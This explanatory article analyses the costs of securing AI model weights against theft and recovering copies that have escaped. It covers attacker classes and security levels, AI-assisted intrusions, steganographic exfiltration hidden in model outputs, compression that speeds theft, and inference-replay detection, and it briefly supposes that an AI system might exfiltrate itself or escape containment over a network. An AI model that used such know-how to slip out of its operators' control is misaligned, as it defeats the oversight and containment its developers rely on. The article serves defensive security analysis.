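# The costs of containing and recovering deployed AI systems and their copies

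## What do containing and recovering an AI system mean, and how are the costs compared?

Containing an AI system means keeping the model, its copies and its actions within the machines and permissions that its operator intended. Recovery means trying to regain control after containment has failed, by stopping, deleting or taking back every copy that matters. The subject involves engineering and law, but much of it is about cost. Some people want a given system or copy stopped while others want it to exist, and both sides need money, staff and time.

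The contest is mostly over a file. A current AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its model weights. A developer produces them by training, which involves passing enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Training occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. The operator loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, which then compute an answer to each new input. A deployment is a model running on particular machines and serving users or doing tasks, together with the software around it, the accounts it can use and the staff who watch it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without that software, those accounts or those staff, but only if they also have suitable chips.

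### Seizing, copying, containing, recovering

Seizing a system means taking over the machines it runs on, or the accounts used to manage them, so that the owner loses control. Police do this when they confiscate a server, and intruders do it when they lock out the administrators.

The owner of a copied AI system still has the original, which keeps serving its users, so the copy may go unnoticed. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for moving the weights out of the operator's machines without permission. An outsider, an employee or the AI system itself could do this.

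A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. An unrestricted line carrying 10 gigabits per second would copy that file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, though disks and network protocols would slow a real transfer somewhat. The time doesn't depend on what the model cost to train, so a billion-dollar model can be copied as quickly as any other model of the same size. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the growth it measured since 2016 continued.

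Containing an AI system is continuous work and involves more than securing the file that holds its weights. A model whose weights never leave the building can still escape containment by using a network connection to break into other people's machines. Recovering a system poses a problem that recovering stolen goods does not, because a thief can return the disk and keep a duplicate. The goal is therefore to recover "every copy that matters", and deciding which copies matter takes some judgment. A forgotten file in a drawer may not matter for years. A running copy probably matters now, though the chips it uses also cost its holder money every hour.

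### Three contests

Writers on security usually call one side the attacker and the other the defender. For AI systems, those terms conflate three contests that work differently: a thief against a developer, a state against a rival's data center, and a responder against copies already outside the developer's control. Here, a responder is anyone who tries to stop or recover a copy, whether a developer, cloud company, police force or government.

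A thief needs only one route to the weights, while the developer has to cover them all, including the network, the staff, the suppliers and the building. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe the same imbalance in software, where defenders have to look for every flaw because attackers can use any that has not been found and fixed. But a thief also has to get past every barrier along the chosen route. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage, including that attackers need only one success, and nine for a defender's advantage, including that attackers must penetrate all defenses. Hardened deployments, which have protection beyond ordinary commercial practice, rely on the thief having to defeat every barrier along a route. The research organization RAND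 grades such protection in five security levels.

When a state attacks a rival's data center to stop an AI system, which side has to be thorough depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker only wants to put one site out of action, it can choose whether to target the power supply, the cooling, the network or the roof, so the rival has to guard them all. But an attacker that wants to deprive the rival of the model altogether has to reach every place that holds the weights, because the rival would still have the model if even one backup disk survived in another city.

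Once copies are outside, the responder must search for them while their holder defends them, mostly by hiding them. The holder needs only one copy to survive, but the responder must check every place a copy could be, because a single remaining copy makes the claim "no copy exists outside" false. A developer can therefore switch from defending to pursuing within an afternoon and still have to account for every possibility.

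### The cost ratio

Either the attacker or the defender may be the side that wants a copy stopped, so it is more consistent to group costs by who wants it stopped. The cost ratio is what that side must spend, divided by what the other side must spend to make or keep the copy. For a theft, this is the developer's security spending divided by the cost of the thief's operation. For an attack on a data center, it is the attacking state's spending on weapons and intelligence divided by the rival's spending on protection and backups. A ratio of 10 means that stopping the copy costs ten dollars for every dollar the other side must spend.

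The cost ratio for the same contest can differ greatly depending on whether it uses total or marginal cost. Marginal cost is the cost of one more attack, copy or removal once a side has its tools and staff. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on security before any attack, and a thief spends $20 million assembling a team and trying to get in. The ratio of the developer's total cost to the thief's is 3. The attempt fails, and the thief tries again with the same team for $1 million, while the developer spends $100,000 investigating the alarm. The marginal ratio for the second attempt is 0.1. The total ratio is relevant to deciding whether to build the defense at all, while the marginal ratio is the one to use when judging which side can keep going.

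Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, shows how easily total and marginal costs get mixed. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic from networks of hijacked computers. Malone put the rental of those networks at $72,000 and compared it with $30.5 million of Estonian security spending, or $424 of defense for every dollar of attack. But most of the $30.5 million is his estimate of the government's security budget for the year, which he derived by applying American spending shares to Estonia. Estonia would presumably have spent most of that money without the attacks. The ratio therefore mostly reflects comparing a total defense cost with something close to the marginal price of a single campaign.

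Costs also differ in whether they recur. A developer pays for guards and monitoring for as long as the weights are worth stealing, whereas a thief can stop paying after one success. After a leak, the responder keeps paying to search for copies, while storing an idle copy costs next to nothing. Running a copy, however, costs money every hour for chips and electricity.

Even a correctly drawn cost ratio does not settle who wins. Missile defense is the standard example. Reports from the Red Sea often mentioned that the US Navy was shooting down $2,000 Houthi drones with $2 million interceptors, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, published by the think tank CSIS, treats that comparison as sometimes useful but potentially misleading. Shiffer (2024), in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, argues that air defense should be judged by the value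 of the ships that survive and the sea-lanes that stay open. If a drone has a 1% chance of destroying a $1 billion ship, the expected loss is $10 million, so a $2 million interceptor is well worth its cost despite the ratio.

Each side's budget and stocks also matter. In *Burn Rate*, written for the advocacy think tank JINSA, Cicurel (2025) estimated that the June 2025 war probably cost Iran more than it cost Israel or the United States, particularly when measured against GDP per capita. But he worried about the supply of interceptors, because the defenders had used so many and restocking is slow. A side can have lower costs than its opponent and still run out of something it needs, which for a responder might be investigators or time.

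A stricter test comes from Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan. In the 1980s he held that a missile defense should be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defense should cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that critics of missile defense embraced the phrase because an interceptor seemed unlikely ever to cost less than a missile. The test makes most sense for an open-ended race in which both sides can and will keep buying. It is less suitable where a single successful attack would do irreparable harm, or where one side runs short early.

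### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international security have debated such comparisons since the 1970s, using the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Robert Jervis, who gave the idea its classic form in 1978, argued that when attacking is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike early. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

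The term has since been applied to much more than territory. Lohn notes that writers on cyber conflict have used it for the stability of relations between states, money spent, damage done, the power to coerce, and even inconvenience, such as an office worker having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. Even estimates of how much money an offensive operation costs, he points out, differ by a factor of a million. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, examine how a released AI model affects society as a whole instead of comparing two opponents. In their account, much depends on who controls the model's distribution.

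Estimates of the cost of Stuxnet, the malicious program with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, can vary greatly depending on what is counted. Malone estimated $4.7 million for the offense, covering ten people for four years, some equipment, one test centrifuge and 25% extra for secrecy. For the defense he used $34.3 million, a share of a guessed Iranian nuclear budget, which gave about seven dollars of defense per dollar of attack. Slayton reached the opposite conclusion about the same operation in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*. In a summary of that research, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she judged that Stuxnet probably cost the offense far more than the defense, because the main expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled pressure in the centrifuges, and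 such knowledge is seldom stored on a computer.

Slayton's argument is stronger, because Malone's budget leaves out the cost of spies. His figures also compare one year of Iranian spending with four years of spending on the attack; using four years for both would raise his ratio to about 29. Slayton adds that the program at stake was worth far more to both sides than either spent, so she prefers to compare benefits minus costs.

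In all these measures, the balance is a fixed number for a given contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides spend more. They define a balance only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One of their two measures, the ratio-for-success, is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. In a theft, this is the cost ratio as defined above, and a higher value means an easier attack. The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of spending.

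In their model of software flaws, a system contains N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D, with neither exceeding N, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. When N is 10 and both sides put in equal effort, that number is 1.6 at 2 units each, 2.5 at 5, 1.6 at 8, and zero at 10. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The ratio-for-success also shifts in the attacker's favor and then in the defender's. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs 2 units against a defender's 5, but 10 against a defender's 9.

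Garfinkel and Dafoe give two reasons for the pattern. The attacker exploits gaps while coverage is thin, and no gaps are left once the defender can cover every point. They use France's Maginot Line as an example. The fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army went around them, so doubling both sides' resources might well have favored France. The argument is limited because it treats a conflict as a single round and needs a defender who invests, which Murphy and Stone think many companies do not. They also observe that real systems keep changing and that every change can introduce new flaws.

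Missile defense is the likely exception. Interceptors sometimes miss, and they interfere with each other if too many are in the air at once. If each interceptor works four times in five and the defender fires one per missile, an average of 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100, so equal growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss stolen models, but their distinction carries over. A data center has many routes into it, but the number is finite, so a developer with enough money might come close to covering them all. The places where a copy could be kept have no such limit, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that putting more copies of software into operation often costs little. If a responder has a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, the chance of finding all of 100 copies is about 37 percent, and of finding all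 of 1,000 about one in 23,000. In practice the chances are not independent, since many copies may share an owner or a cloud provider, and a responder who finds one may find others through it. This helps much more against a careless holder than against one who has deliberately scattered the copies.

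## What does it cost to steal a model from a hardened deployment, and to prevent it?

In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out to list the ways to steal a model's weights and who might use them. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in national security, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that help a thief reach the weights and take them. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

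Nevo and colleagues sorted the methods of stealing a model into nine categories, which include software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered equipment from suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation, which uses a model's answers to copy its abilities without access to the model's file. The methods vary widely in cost. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, while about a dozen of the methods are probably feasible only for states. Nevo and colleagues concluded that, in most cases, being vulnerable to a single method can be enough to compromise an organization's security.

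### Five classes of attacker

The same report contains the scale that most later work uses to classify attackers. The scale has five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each defined by the staff, time and money behind one operation.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyists |
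| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
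| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders have far less money than criminal syndicates, but they start with access. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes, so a deployment at SL3 should withstand attackers in OC3 and below. The researchers asked experts how feasible each attack method was for each class, then generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The feasibility scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. The highest levels are less certain than the lowest because experts differed considerably over what states can do and how to stop them.

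The budgets leave out what the attacker already owns. An OC4 operation employs 100 people for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 each, which would barely pay experienced specialists and wouldn't cover their equipment. Under the definition, the attacker also has "vast infrastructure" and state help such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The $10 million is therefore close to a marginal cost, and a state without those assets would pay far more for its first theft.

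Even so, $10 million is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If a thief values a model at what it cost to train, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success exceeds the cost of the attempt divided by the cost of training. For a $10 million operation, that threshold is about 13% against a $78 million model and 1% against a billion-dollar model. As training gets more expensive, then, a developer has to improve its security just to deter the same thieves. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reasons similarly in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). It expects capable states and sophisticated insiders to be among the attackers because so much value is concentrated in these data centers.

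Training cost is only a proxy for the value of the weights. A thief without suitable chips might get little out of them, and a state might pay more than the training cost to save two years.

### What each level of protection costs

Some early steps are fairly cheap. Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and have outside specialists test their defenses by attacking them. They thought developers could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. Removing a spare copy or an unnecessary account is better value than guarding it, because removal permanently eliminates one way to steal the weights.

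RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out in detail what SL3 requires. It lists 262 controls, or specific security requirements, adapted from a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers rate as highly feasible. A developer should be able to introduce the controls within six to 12 months.

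An invented staffing plan can turn the schedule into a rough cost. If 100 people at $400,000 a year worked on SL3 for nine months, the developer would spend $30 million on staff. An OC3 attacker spends at most $1 million, so the ratio of the developer's spending to the attacker's would be at least 30 for one attack. But the same controls also protect against later attacks. For 50 attacks at $1 million each, the ratio falls to 0.6, before counting the developer's running costs. Whether SL3 looks expensive therefore depends heavily on how often attackers try.

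At SL5, the main constraint shifts from money to time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data center companies. The draft concentrates on measures that a developer must plan years ahead, including buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to.

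In the draft's design, the developer's internal network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. The weights stay within smaller isolated zones of that network, each in a single building, where only software the developer has tested and signed can run. Staff need the highest level of vetting to enter sensitive areas unescorted, and even then a second person must be present. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent a thief from moving the weights out if everything else fails.

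Some of this conflicts with how developers work today. Companies that spread one training run over several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training this way may be infeasible. They also point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the security of a separate processor, and that commercial chipmakers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer can't buy them as soon as the danger becomes obvious.

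Even paying for the whole list would not guarantee security. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. They also doubt that current methods can catch malicious material that a sophisticated adversary has planted in training data. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are also worth stealing. RAND has extended its framework to cover them and regards them as far harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

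A developer can make the problem smaller by protecting only inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models. Designers would divide the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. The RAND researchers believe developers could build such facilities now with proven technology.

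In the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. The newer design largely avoids this obstacle by limiting connectivity, keeping the software fixed and letting few people near the machines. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit its use elsewhere.

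For a company that sells access to its models, those sacrifices could cost more than the building. An isolated model can't serve millions of customers, and fixed software makes it slow to improve. But Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect it to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Isolation would then cost it less revenue just as the weights became more attractive to steal. This seems the best economic case for SL5, though it depends on that forecast.

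In the policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is the best-known figure for the full price. Under the proposal, the US government would first test the technology in small pilot sites that handle inference but not the main stage of training. It would then own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners.

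Even $20 billion of defense would be 20 times the $1 billion cost of an OC5 operation, but that ratio, like Malone's figures for Estonia, wrongly counts things the defender would have bought anyway. Nevo's figure covers entire facilities, and he doesn't separate out the cost of security. If security made up a fifth of a $30 billion project, the ratio would be 6. It would fall further if several states attacked, since each would pay for its own operation while the developer would build the facility only once.

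### Does the thief have the cheaper job?

One argument that the attacker has the advantage is that a developer at SL3 has to maintain 262 controls, while a thief needs only one gap that leads to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

States also spread their costs over many operations. According to the 2024 report, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The report cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A state that has already paid for its tools, trained its staff and placed its listening posts can use them against an AI developer for a fraction of their original cost. The developer gets some of the same benefit, since one control works against many attackers, but its controls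 protect only its own systems.

The argument in the developer's favor is that a thief must do more than get into the network. Suppose a theft takes five steps: entering the network, obtaining an authorized person's access, reaching the machines that hold the weights, getting the weights in usable form, and moving them out. Suppose also that each step succeeds half the time, and that success at one step does not change the odds at the next. The chance of completing all five is then 0.5^5, or about 3%.

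If each of five steps costs $200,000 and has a 50% chance of success, and any failure sends the thief back to the start, the average attempt costs about $390,000, because most attempts end early. The thief needs 32 attempts on average, so a completed theft costs about $12.4 million, compared with $1 million if no step could fail. A sixth barrier of the same strength, which the developer pays for once, would roughly double the thief's expected cost to $25.2 million. For n steps that each cost c and succeed with probability p, the expected cost of a theft is c(1 − pⁿ)/((1 − p)pⁿ).

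This result depends heavily on the thief having to start over after each failure. If the thief can stay inside unnoticed and retry only the step that failed, each step takes two tries on average and the whole theft costs $2 million. Layers of defense are worth much less if nobody detects and removes the intruder. Monitoring and staff to respond to alarms are therefore very valuable, and both are recurring costs.

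Real barriers are also seldom independent, since one administrator's account may open several of them. If the thief has a 10% chance of finding a shortcut past all five barriers, the chance of success on a single attempt rises from 3% to about 13%. An insider may begin with such a shortcut. But the example also omits the chance that a failed attempt alerts the developer and makes the next one harder.

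Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. At about 3% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 96%. The attacker's advantage in needing only one success can therefore outweigh the developer's advantage in having many barriers, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make before the developer finds and closes the gaps.

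Experiments on this question are scarce. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran one with AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and take actions on a computer. They staged 23 matches on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team attacked the other team's computer while a second repaired its own team's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had 15 minutes.

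The 46 attacking agents broke into the opposing machine 13 times (28.3%). The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 25 cases (54.3%), and the difference was statistically significant. But the defenders made a repair that left the service fully available in only 23.9% of cases, and they did so while also keeping every attacker out in only 15.2%. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

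The two sides may still have differed. With only 46 results, the confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers. That comparison is also strict only towards defenders. It counts breaking in as success for attackers, though this is just the first stage of an attack, and stealing weights would take several more. Six of the 46 attackers went on to capture a file that proved ordinary user access, and only one (about 2%) gained full control of the machine.

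This experiment also has limits. Balassone and colleagues note that 15 minutes may be too short for a long attack. The defenders started with full control of their own machines, and people sometimes had to steer the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose software ran the agents, and the team urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of that kind. The model they used is also well over a year old. The experiment is still useful as evidence about repairs, because more than half of the apparently successful defenses failed once the service had to stay online, and developers with paying customers face the same trade-off.

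### What AI does to the price of an intrusion

Models have improved quickly since that experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best data on their capabilities and costs. In one of its tests, an attacker must complete 32 steps in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the test. The Decoder reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months,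 down from eight months in its estimate the previous November. Both new models exceeded the faster trend.

Attacking a network with an AI model costs little by the standards of espionage. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with the earlier Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, but these cheaper models stopped well short of the end. On smaller tasks that both models in a pair could always solve, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

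The cost of a completed attack is less clear. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, puts Mythos's price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6. At that price, a full run would cost about $425. With six successes in ten, a completed attack would average around $700, or about $1,400 at the April rate of three in ten. A human expert charging $100 an hour would charge $2,000 for the same 20 hours. Bowley was skeptical of the larger claims made for Mythos, partly because the steps take unequal amounts of work. The best run by Opus 4.6 had completed 22 of the 32 steps, but he calculated that this was less than half the work in human hours.

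The difference between $700 and $2,000 matters little to a state with a $10 million budget. The share of the budget that pays for work AI can do matters much more. Suppose skilled computer work makes up 60% of an OC4 operation and AI cuts its price by 90%. The operation would still cost $4.6 million, because informants, physical access and intelligence would cost the same as before. Slayton found that intelligence was the main expense of Stuxnet. If thefts of weights are similar, cheap AI labor will reduce their cost by less than the test results might suggest.

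The effect on smaller attackers could be greater. RAND defines its attacker classes by comparison with human teams, so a lone professional with $10,000 and a capable model might do work that once took the ten people of OC3. A developer that built its defenses for one class could then face attacks typical of the next class up, even if attackers' budgets had not grown.

These attackers may not have to wait long for suitable models, either. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in its security tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines pays only for computing, and no company can cut off their access.

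AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and that the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. A hardened deployment differs on all three points. AISI's results apply mainly to the middle steps of the five-step example, and they give little indication of how often an intruder would have to start again.

Developers can buy the same abilities, so AI does not clearly favor attackers. AISI found that Mythos did better the more tokens it used. Drew Breunig concluded, in an argument relayed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that hardening a system now means spending more tokens on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If that is right, a rich developer starts from a strong position. At $85 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 long searches of its own systems. In Garfinkel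 and Dafoe's model, this kind of spending eventually leaves an attacker with no usable flaws.

But defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. In a two-week effort, AISI staff used several models to look for faulty settings in a test version of their own research platform, and they found and repaired several real problems. A leading AI company's software can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, so repairs there would be a much larger job, and each would have to keep the service running. For reasons of this kind, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to help attackers more in the short term. They thought defenders could later gain the advantage, given a coordinated effort and software designed for security from the start.

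They also found that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people with fraudulent messages and faked voices, while most AI attacks on software remained in the laboratory. If a developer's machines are well protected, deceiving its employees may be a cheaper way to steal a model than attacking the machines.

### Where developers stand

Developers' published policies are mostly promises about future models, and they provide little evidence of what a company's defenses could withstand today. Nevo reviewed those promises in 2025 and found them weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which is meant to stop attackers with budgets up to $10,000, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In his reading, OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more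 likely. These are one critic's judgments, and the companies may have tightened their policies since.

The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so leading developers presumably don't have it now. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to the draft, though those named don't necessarily endorse it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, but that the practice would probably decline. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which reviews threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations, was still an initial draft for public comment in July.

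Nevo doubts that competition will fix this. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He therefore wants the US government to pay for developing the tools before anyone is required to use them. With the tools ready, developers could put off the larger expenses and the loss of outside connections until a model seemed dangerous enough to justify them, and then protect it quickly.

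## How much do limits on outgoing data slow a theft?

The last step of a theft is moving the weights out, and the size of the file makes this harder. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) points out that weights have to leave a data center either physically, such as on a hard drive, or through its internet connection. If guards reliably prevent physical removal, only the connection is left. But a data center that serves customers can't close its connection, because it has to send them answers. An intruder who controls the machines could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, a practice known as steganography.

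One customer's answers contain far less data than a model's weights, but all customers' answers together can contain more. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A one-terabyte file of weights is 33 million times larger. However, 100 million such users would receive 3 terabytes a day.

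*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. Ideally, the cap would be high enough to serve customers but too low to let the weights out, even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers. A cap on outgoing data, or egress, works against every attack that uses the connection. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out.

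A cap on outgoing data only makes sense if normal traffic is not vastly larger than the file of weights. A reply under Greenblatt's post describes this as a core assumption that is reasonably likely to hold for a developer's most capable model. If customers received a thousand terabytes a day, a cap high enough to let their answers through would also let a terabyte of weights out in under two minutes.

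### Time to steal

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which stolen data can leave unnoticed. That rate is the outgoing traffic multiplied by the share that can secretly carry stolen data. Suppose the file is 1,000 gigabytes and the data center sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If all the traffic could carry stolen data, the theft would take about one day. If only 0.5% could, the thief would get 5 gigabytes a day and need 200 days.

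Brown and colleagues break the calculation into more parts:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here T is the time in days, M is the size of the file, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hide data. The paper applies this formula to a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 terabytes, and assumes a thief with up to 200,000 accounts who can hide data in up to a tenth of the output.

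At those upper limits, stealing the uncompressed file through text alone would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days, because images are much larger than text. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size would cut these times to 188 days with text alone and less than four days with images. Voice and video would shorten them much further. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and sound on separate machines from those that hold the language model, so that no machine with access to the weights sends out such large files.

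Compression is probably the biggest weakness in the case for limiting outgoing data. Developers compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to about a fourteenth of its size and retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about a seventh of its size fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, though it received much less retraining. The paper's highest figure, 100-fold compression or more, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not test whether that model still worked well.

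In the 200-day example, even a 16-fold reduction in file size would shorten the theft to 12.5 days. The reduction would be smaller if the 1-terabyte file were already compressed.

The length of a theft matters partly because the thief may be caught before finishing. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance of completing a T-day theft unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. When p is 1%, a one-day theft succeeds 99% of the time, a 12.5-day theft 88% and a 200-day theft 13%. But Brown and colleagues assume p is only 0.1%, which would let even a 200-day theft succeed 82% of the time. Slowing a theft is therefore of limited use unless the developer is also trying to detect it.

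Developers can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that a language model used as a compressor reduced a large set of chat logs to 18% of their original size, and that versions adapted to each topic reduced them to about 9%. A developer who compressed outgoing text this way could set a much lower cap on outgoing data without cutting customers off.

The same paper tests a more extreme arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the full answer and a strong model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from it, sending ten bits per problem. With this help, the weaker model solved 23% to 72% of the problems on the easier tests that it had failed but stronger models could solve, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But on the easier tests it often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the gain there came from checking its work. The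 method is also untested on open-ended writing, which makes it hard to recommend for a general chatbot.

### Replaying the answers

The 0.5% in the example comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method limits the share of traffic that can carry hidden data, so it works even when total traffic stays the same.

A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, another machine should pick the same tokens. An intruder who wants to hide a message in the answer has to change some of those tokens.

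In the proposed system, the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then replays a random sample and compares the tokens. The security team investigates when the differences are too large to have an innocent cause.

Some differences have an innocent cause. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a chip is handling. The effect is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points in the resulting answers, the model continued in two different ways.

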